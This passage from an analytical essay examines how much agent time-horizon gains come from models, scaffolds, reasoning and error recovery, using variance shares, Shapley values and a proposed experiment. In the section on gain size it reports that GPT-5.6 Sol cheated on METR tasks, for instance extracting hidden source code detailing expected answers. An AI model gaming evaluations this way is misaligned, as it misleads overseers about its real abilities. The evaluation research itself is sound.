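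A feature can likewise help one model and not another. When Wang, Zhao and Ding removed the tool that kept a plan in view, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on browser tasks fell from 18% to zero, and it ended its attempts much sooner. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate did not change. Training can also make a model depend on a particular scaffold. In a study that Liu and Han cite, models trained on transcripts from one scaffold scored up to 29 points lower when researchers ran them in another.

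### Dividing scores among model, scaffold and pairing

*MedicalHarness* includes a way to measure all of this at once. Every model runs in every scaffold several times, and the average score *y* in each set of runs is the sum of five parts:

$$y_{msr} = \mu + a_m + b_s + c_{ms} + e_{msr}$$

Here μ is the overall average, *a* is how far model *m* is above or below it, and *b* is the same for scaffold *s*. The interaction *c* is the extra gain or loss from pairing that model with that scaffold, and *e* is what remains for run *r*, which reflects chance. Squaring *a*, *b*, *c* and *e* and adding up each one over all runs divides the total variation in scores into shares.

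Suppose one model scores 40% in scaffold A and 50% in scaffold B, while another scores 60% and 90%. The overall average is 60%. The models' averages are 15 points either side of that, and the scaffolds' are 10 points either side. Adding those two effects to the overall average gives 85% for the better model in the better scaffold. Its actual score is 90%, so the interaction adds 5 points. Squaring the three effects gives 225, 100 and 25, so the model accounts for 64% of the variance, the scaffold for 29% and the interaction for 7%.

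Wang, Zhao and Ding ran five open models in five scaffolds, three times each, on 107 medical tasks of four kinds. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12%, and chance for 18%. For finding facts in long patient records, however, the scaffold and interaction together accounted for 40%. For workflows with many documents, where agents rarely succeeded, chance accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model did.

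Dan and colleagues attribute only 0.29% of the variance to the scaffold, 2.65% to the model and 0.36% to the interaction. Differences between tasks account for 31.7%, and the remaining 65% is unexplained. Their scaffold figure isn't directly comparable with the medical one, which is about 40 times larger, because they divided the variance in pass-or-fail results of single attempts, which depend heavily on the task and on chance. Wang, Zhao and Ding divided the variance in averages over many tasks, where those influences mostly cancel out.

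Leaving out tasks and chance makes the two results easier to compare. The following calculation is not in either paper:

| Share of the remaining variance | Software tasks | Medical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 80% | 71% |
| Scaffold | 9% | 15% |
| Interaction | 11% | 15% |

The two studies therefore agree fairly closely, and neither suggests that scaffolds hardly matter or that they matter more than models. The comparison is rough because Dan and colleagues ran each combination only once, so chance accounts for some of their scaffold and interaction shares. The shares also depend on which models a study includes. Adding a very weak model would raise the models' share even if the scaffolds stayed the same.

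### Why these shares do not measure progress

The share of variance that scaffolds explain among today's agents doesn't measure how much scaffolds have contributed to progress since 2023. Suppose that letting agents run code raises their success rate from 20% to 60%, and that every scaffold now in use allows it. This feature would have added 40 points, but it would explain none of the variance among today's agents because they all have it. A large share today wouldn't prove a large contribution to progress either, because scaffolds may have differed just as much in 2023.

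None of these comparisons ran old models in new scaffolds, which would provide the most direct evidence. Liu and Han did the reverse, running Claude Opus 5 in a version of Claude Code from a year earlier. Its score was within one task of its score in the newer version. They also cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain for a fixed model, while token use nearly doubled. Recent scaffold updates therefore seem to have done little to improve those models' performance.

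Scaffolds could have helped older models more, since those models generally had smaller context windows and, judging by METR's transcripts of GPT-4 1106, got stuck in loops more often. A scaffold can help with both problems. Gemini Flash 3.0's results in MobileRun suggest that a better scaffold can make up for two generations of model development, at least when an agent has to recover after a run has gone wrong.

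METR's curve gives a rough estimate of how much such gains would lengthen time horizons. If the slope β is 1, a scaffold that raises success from 50% to 55% on tasks at an agent's horizon lengthens that horizon by about 22%, and one that raises success to 70% multiplies it by about 2.3. The horizon grew twelvefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. On a logarithmic scale, the five-point gain would explain only about 8% of that growth, and the 20-point gain about a third.

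## Why the contributions have not been separated, and what experiment would do it

The claim that a scaffold explains 8% or a third of the growth in time horizons assumes that it adds the same amount to every model. If it helps newer models more than older ones, its share depends on how the analyst calculates it. A non-exhaustive search up to December 2026 found no independent study that divides the gain among step accuracy, recovery, reasoning and scaffolds.

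### The causes work together

Suppose an old model in an old scaffold completes 20% of a set of tasks, and engineers then replace the model, the scaffold or both. The figures are invented:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 25% |
| New model | 35% | 60% |

The total gain is 40 points. If the engineers replace the model first, the new model adds 15 points and the scaffold then adds 25. If they start with the scaffold, it adds 5 points and the new model then adds 35. The model's contribution is therefore either 15 or 35 points, depending on the order, and the results give no reason to prefer one order over the other.

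The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages each part's contribution over every possible order. Here it gives the model 25 points and the scaffold 15. For *n* parts, the value of part *i* is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

*N* is the set of all the parts, *S* is a set of parts the engineers have already replaced, and *v*(*S*) is the success rate with those parts replaced. The fraction weights each *S* by how often it comes up when the engineers replace the parts in random order.

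The average divides credit fairly, but it doesn't predict the effect of a particular change. A company that already uses the new scaffold would gain 35 points from the new model, not the average of 25.

Averaging can also hide an effect completely. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold features on short question-answering tasks. One feature prompted the model to evaluate its own work after each step. Adding it to an agent that already had tools lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.284 to 0.212, on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.369 to 0.441. The average change across the two models is zero, although the feature affected both. When Liu repeated the test ten times, the smaller model's score still fell, but by about half as much. The evidence for the larger model's gain comes from a single round.

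Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, came closer to dividing success among abilities. They built an agent from four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They ran all 16 combinations in which each module used either Llama 3 8B or the model being tested, then calculated each module's Shapley value. They compared each model with this weak baseline and did not study progress over time, but their method could measure progress if the baseline were GPT-4 and the replacement a recent successor. A harder problem is that the modules don't correspond neatly to abilities, since reflecting on a failure also takes reasoning.

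One kind of mistake can also lead to another during a run. In the runs Rahman and colleagues studied, faulty actions made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. An analyst would therefore mostly blame execution if they counted every mistake, but reasoning and planning if they counted only the first.

### Training improves several abilities at once

In reinforcement learning on agent tasks, a model attempts each task several times, an automatic test marks the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to act as it did in the better ones. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, describe a common version called GRPO. It scores each attempt against the others at the same task:

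$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

*R* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each pass scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The score applies to everything the model wrote during the attempt. A passing run might contain a careful calculation, a clever inference and a mistake the agent repaired, and training would reinforce all three.

Simpler kinds of training can also improve both error avoidance and error recovery. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) quadrupled the "supervision horizon", roughly how much of a long run the model learns from. On 36 tasks, the number of successful runs in which the agent foresaw a problem and avoided it rose from 42 to 54. The number in which it made an error and repaired it rose from 27 to 42.

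Developers could also lengthen horizons without improving any general ability. *How to game the METR plot* points out that HCAST's task descriptions are public, and that many of the tasks lasting a few hours are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning work. A developer could pay for training examples of those kinds. The model would then probably make fewer slips and get past more hard steps on METR's tasks, partly because it had trained on similar tasks.

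### Training aimed at recovery

Some researchers train agents directly to recover from errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) lists several methods, which use test results, diagnostic feedback or corrections from a teacher. The cleanest test of what such training adds is in *CUA-Recovery* (2026), where Hu, Li and colleagues trained copies of one open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on different examples from the same set of desktop workflows. One copy learned from successful runs, and another learned from the same amount of text drawn from runs that had gone wrong and then recovered.

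| Training examples | Desktop tasks completed from scratch | Web tasks completed from scratch | Inherited errors noticed | Tasks completed after an inherited error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 24.1% | 19.9% | 0.2% |
| Successful runs | 13.8% | 28.4% | 23.6% | 0.3% |
| Recoveries | 24.5% | 34.9% | 35.2% | 1.9% |

A task counted as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On desktop tasks started from scratch, training on recovery examples raised success about three times as much as training on successful runs did. On web tasks, which were not part of the training, it raised success two and a half times as much. This is good evidence that practice at recovery can improve overall performance.

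It is less clear that the model improved because it recovered from more errors. Its score on desktop tasks started from scratch rose 15 points, but it still completed only 1.9% of tasks after an inherited error. The inherited errors came from failed runs, so the model may have become better at fixing easier mistakes that this test left out. Hu and colleagues produced the training examples by giving the model hints about what had gone wrong, and used a teacher model when hints were not enough. They removed the hints before training, but the examples may still have taught the model better problem-solving as well as better recovery.

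Xie and colleagues tested recovery within reinforcement learning. When their 9-billion-parameter model failed a task, they saved the state of the computer and later had the model make 16 new attempts from that point. After this training, it solved 34.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 28.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The difference is about six tasks out of 89, so chance could explain it.

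The same model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, which involves no tools or broken files to repair, also rose, from 73.3% before any training to 93.3%, or six more of the 30 problems. Some of that gain may come from the first stage of training, in which the model imitated a stronger one. Either way, a programme designed to teach recovery seems to have improved reasoning as well. The programme's benefit on Terminal-Bench also depended on the scaffold. It was 14.6 points in the scaffold used for training and 6.7 in mini-SWE-agent.

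### What outsiders can examine

Researchers could test checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training, to see whether recovery improved before reasoning, after it or at the same time. Outsiders rarely get them. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw thinking, which ordinary users usually can't see. Its list of what OpenAI provided includes no earlier checkpoints. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post, but says their review did not change its conclusions.

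Older models are also hard to retest. When METR released version 1.1 of its estimates in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, because developers had withdrawn some models and others would have needed major changes to the scaffold. METR also replaced its evaluation software and changed the tasks at the same time, so we can't tell which change moved a given model's horizon.

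One researcher used task data from METR to try to explain why current agents are much stronger at some kinds of task than at others, a pattern called the "capabilities spike". GPT-5.4 entered each task's environment and graded the task on about 25 properties, such as whether the agent would get useful error messages, whether it could undo mistakes, and whether familiar approaches would be enough. For each task, the researcher then calculated how far a model's success differed from what METR's curve predicts for a task of that length, and averaged the difference over four recent models.

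The result was mostly null. The three properties the researcher had named in advance as most promising all had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was in the opposite direction from the one expected. In the wider set, only whether familiar approaches would be enough had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and it barely reached significance on one of three measures. The researcher still thinks the spike is real, and suspects that the grading was too crude and METR's tasks too similar to reveal it.

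A clear result would have shown what makes a task hard for agents in 2026, but not what has improved since 2023, because all four models were recent. Repeating the analysis with GPT-4 would be more informative. If success had risen most on tasks with good error messages, for example, that would be evidence that the gains came from error recovery.

### How large is the gain?

An analyst also needs to know how large a gain there is to divide. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its standard scaffold. On one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats such runs:

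| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. They are about 3.5, 6 and 8 doublings above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon. A better scaffold that doubled the horizon would account for 29% of the growth under the strictest rule and 12% under the most lenient.

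METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is the most sensible choice for this purpose because a run in which the agent found the answer is little evidence of its ability to do the work. But an agent that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, in which case the rule understates what it can do.

### An experiment that could divide the gain

The experiment would need at least four generations of models from the same developer. Open models would be best because nobody can withdraw them. Each would run in the same two scaffolds, one minimal and one current, with thinking off, low and high. Researchers would then give every combination four versions of each task:

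| Version | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| From scratch | The gain that needs explaining |
| From scratch, with a correct plan | How much depends on working out what to do |
| From just before a recorded mistake | How well the agent continues a half-finished run |
| From just after the same mistake | How much the mistake costs it |

With 60 tasks and five runs of each version, the experiment would take 28,800 runs. Khanal and colleagues completed about four-fifths as many, so the number is manageable. Longer tasks and more expensive models would make each run cost more, though.

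The plan would have to list the steps without giving any results, or it would do some of the execution too. Suppose a new model scores 60% and an old one 20% without a plan, and they score 65% and 45% with one. The plan cuts the gap from 40 points to 20, so up to half of the gain came from better planning. The rest would come from carrying out the plan, repairing mistakes and any reasoning needed along the way.

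The experiment should give every model the same errors to correct, because a strong model's own errors are likely to be harder to correct. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest model, which was initially right 94% of the time, corrected only 16.7%.

The mistakes should also come from several models. In Hu and colleagues' study, Kimi K3 completed 66.9% of desktop tasks from scratch, and their small recovery-trained model completed 24.5%. But when both took over immediately after one of Kimi K3's mistakes, the small model completed 16.6% of tasks and Kimi K3 completed 11.6%. Kimi K3 had already failed all of these runs, which put it at a disadvantage. Some tests should also start well after the mistake, because the median error in the same study took 17 steps to become apparent.

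Researchers would grade the difficulty of each important step by restoring the correct state before it and having every model attempt it about ten times. This would separate the steps a model always fails from those it sometimes gets wrong. Researchers would have to grade the steps separately for each model, because Pushkin and Abbé found that different models have trouble with different steps. A few tests should start one or two steps earlier, because starting there was enough to get GPT-5.2 past its hardest move.

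Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Main cause of the gain | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Step accuracy | Newer models keep most of their lead when all models have a plan. They make fewer slips on steps that older models usually get right, and most new successes are on tasks that older models sometimes passed. |
| Error recovery | The difference between starting just before and just after a mistake shrinks with each generation. |
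| Reasoning | A plan closes much of the gap between generations, or newer models pass steps that older ones failed every time. |
| Scaffold | Older models catch up with much of the progress when they run in the current scaffold. |

Greater knowledge could also explain why a newer model passes a step that the older one failed. Giving the older model the relevant documentation would help check this. If it then passed, it had probably lacked information rather than the ability to reason.

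If newer models do better only because they think for longer, turning thinking off should remove most of the gap between generations. But models have also improved at working without thinking. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate of 8 minutes to 1 hour for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when it can't write out its thinking, on a different set of tasks from METR's. The same researchers had predicted that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. A gap that remained with thinking off could therefore still come from better reasoning.

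These comparisons would show which abilities had improved, but not yet how much each contributed. For that, researchers could let one model do the work and another take over after each mistake, handing back once the problem is fixed. The second model would not be told that anything was wrong, so it would have to notice the mistake itself. In this invented example, the old and new models share the work in every possible way:

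| | Old model repairs | New model repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Old model does the work | 20% | 30% |
| New model does the work | 45% | 60% |

Better repairs add 10 or 15 points, depending on whether they are introduced before or after better initial work, for a Shapley average of 12.5. Better initial work adds the other 27.5. The handover would test this split directly, whereas counting mistakes and repairs, as in the comparison of two Claude models, can only estimate it. The supplied plans and graded steps could help divide the 27.5 points between reasoning and step accuracy.

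The handover requires tasks in which researchers know the correct result of every step, so they can tell when a mistake has occurred. Hu and colleagues built 477 such workflows, which suggests the handover is feasible for office work. It would be much harder for open-ended research, where there may be several good ways to proceed and researchers may not agree on where a run went wrong.

Even then, the experiment would not show which part of training had produced each improvement. A developer could find out by training copies of a leading model from the same checkpoint, with and without practice at recovering from errors, and running the same tests on each.
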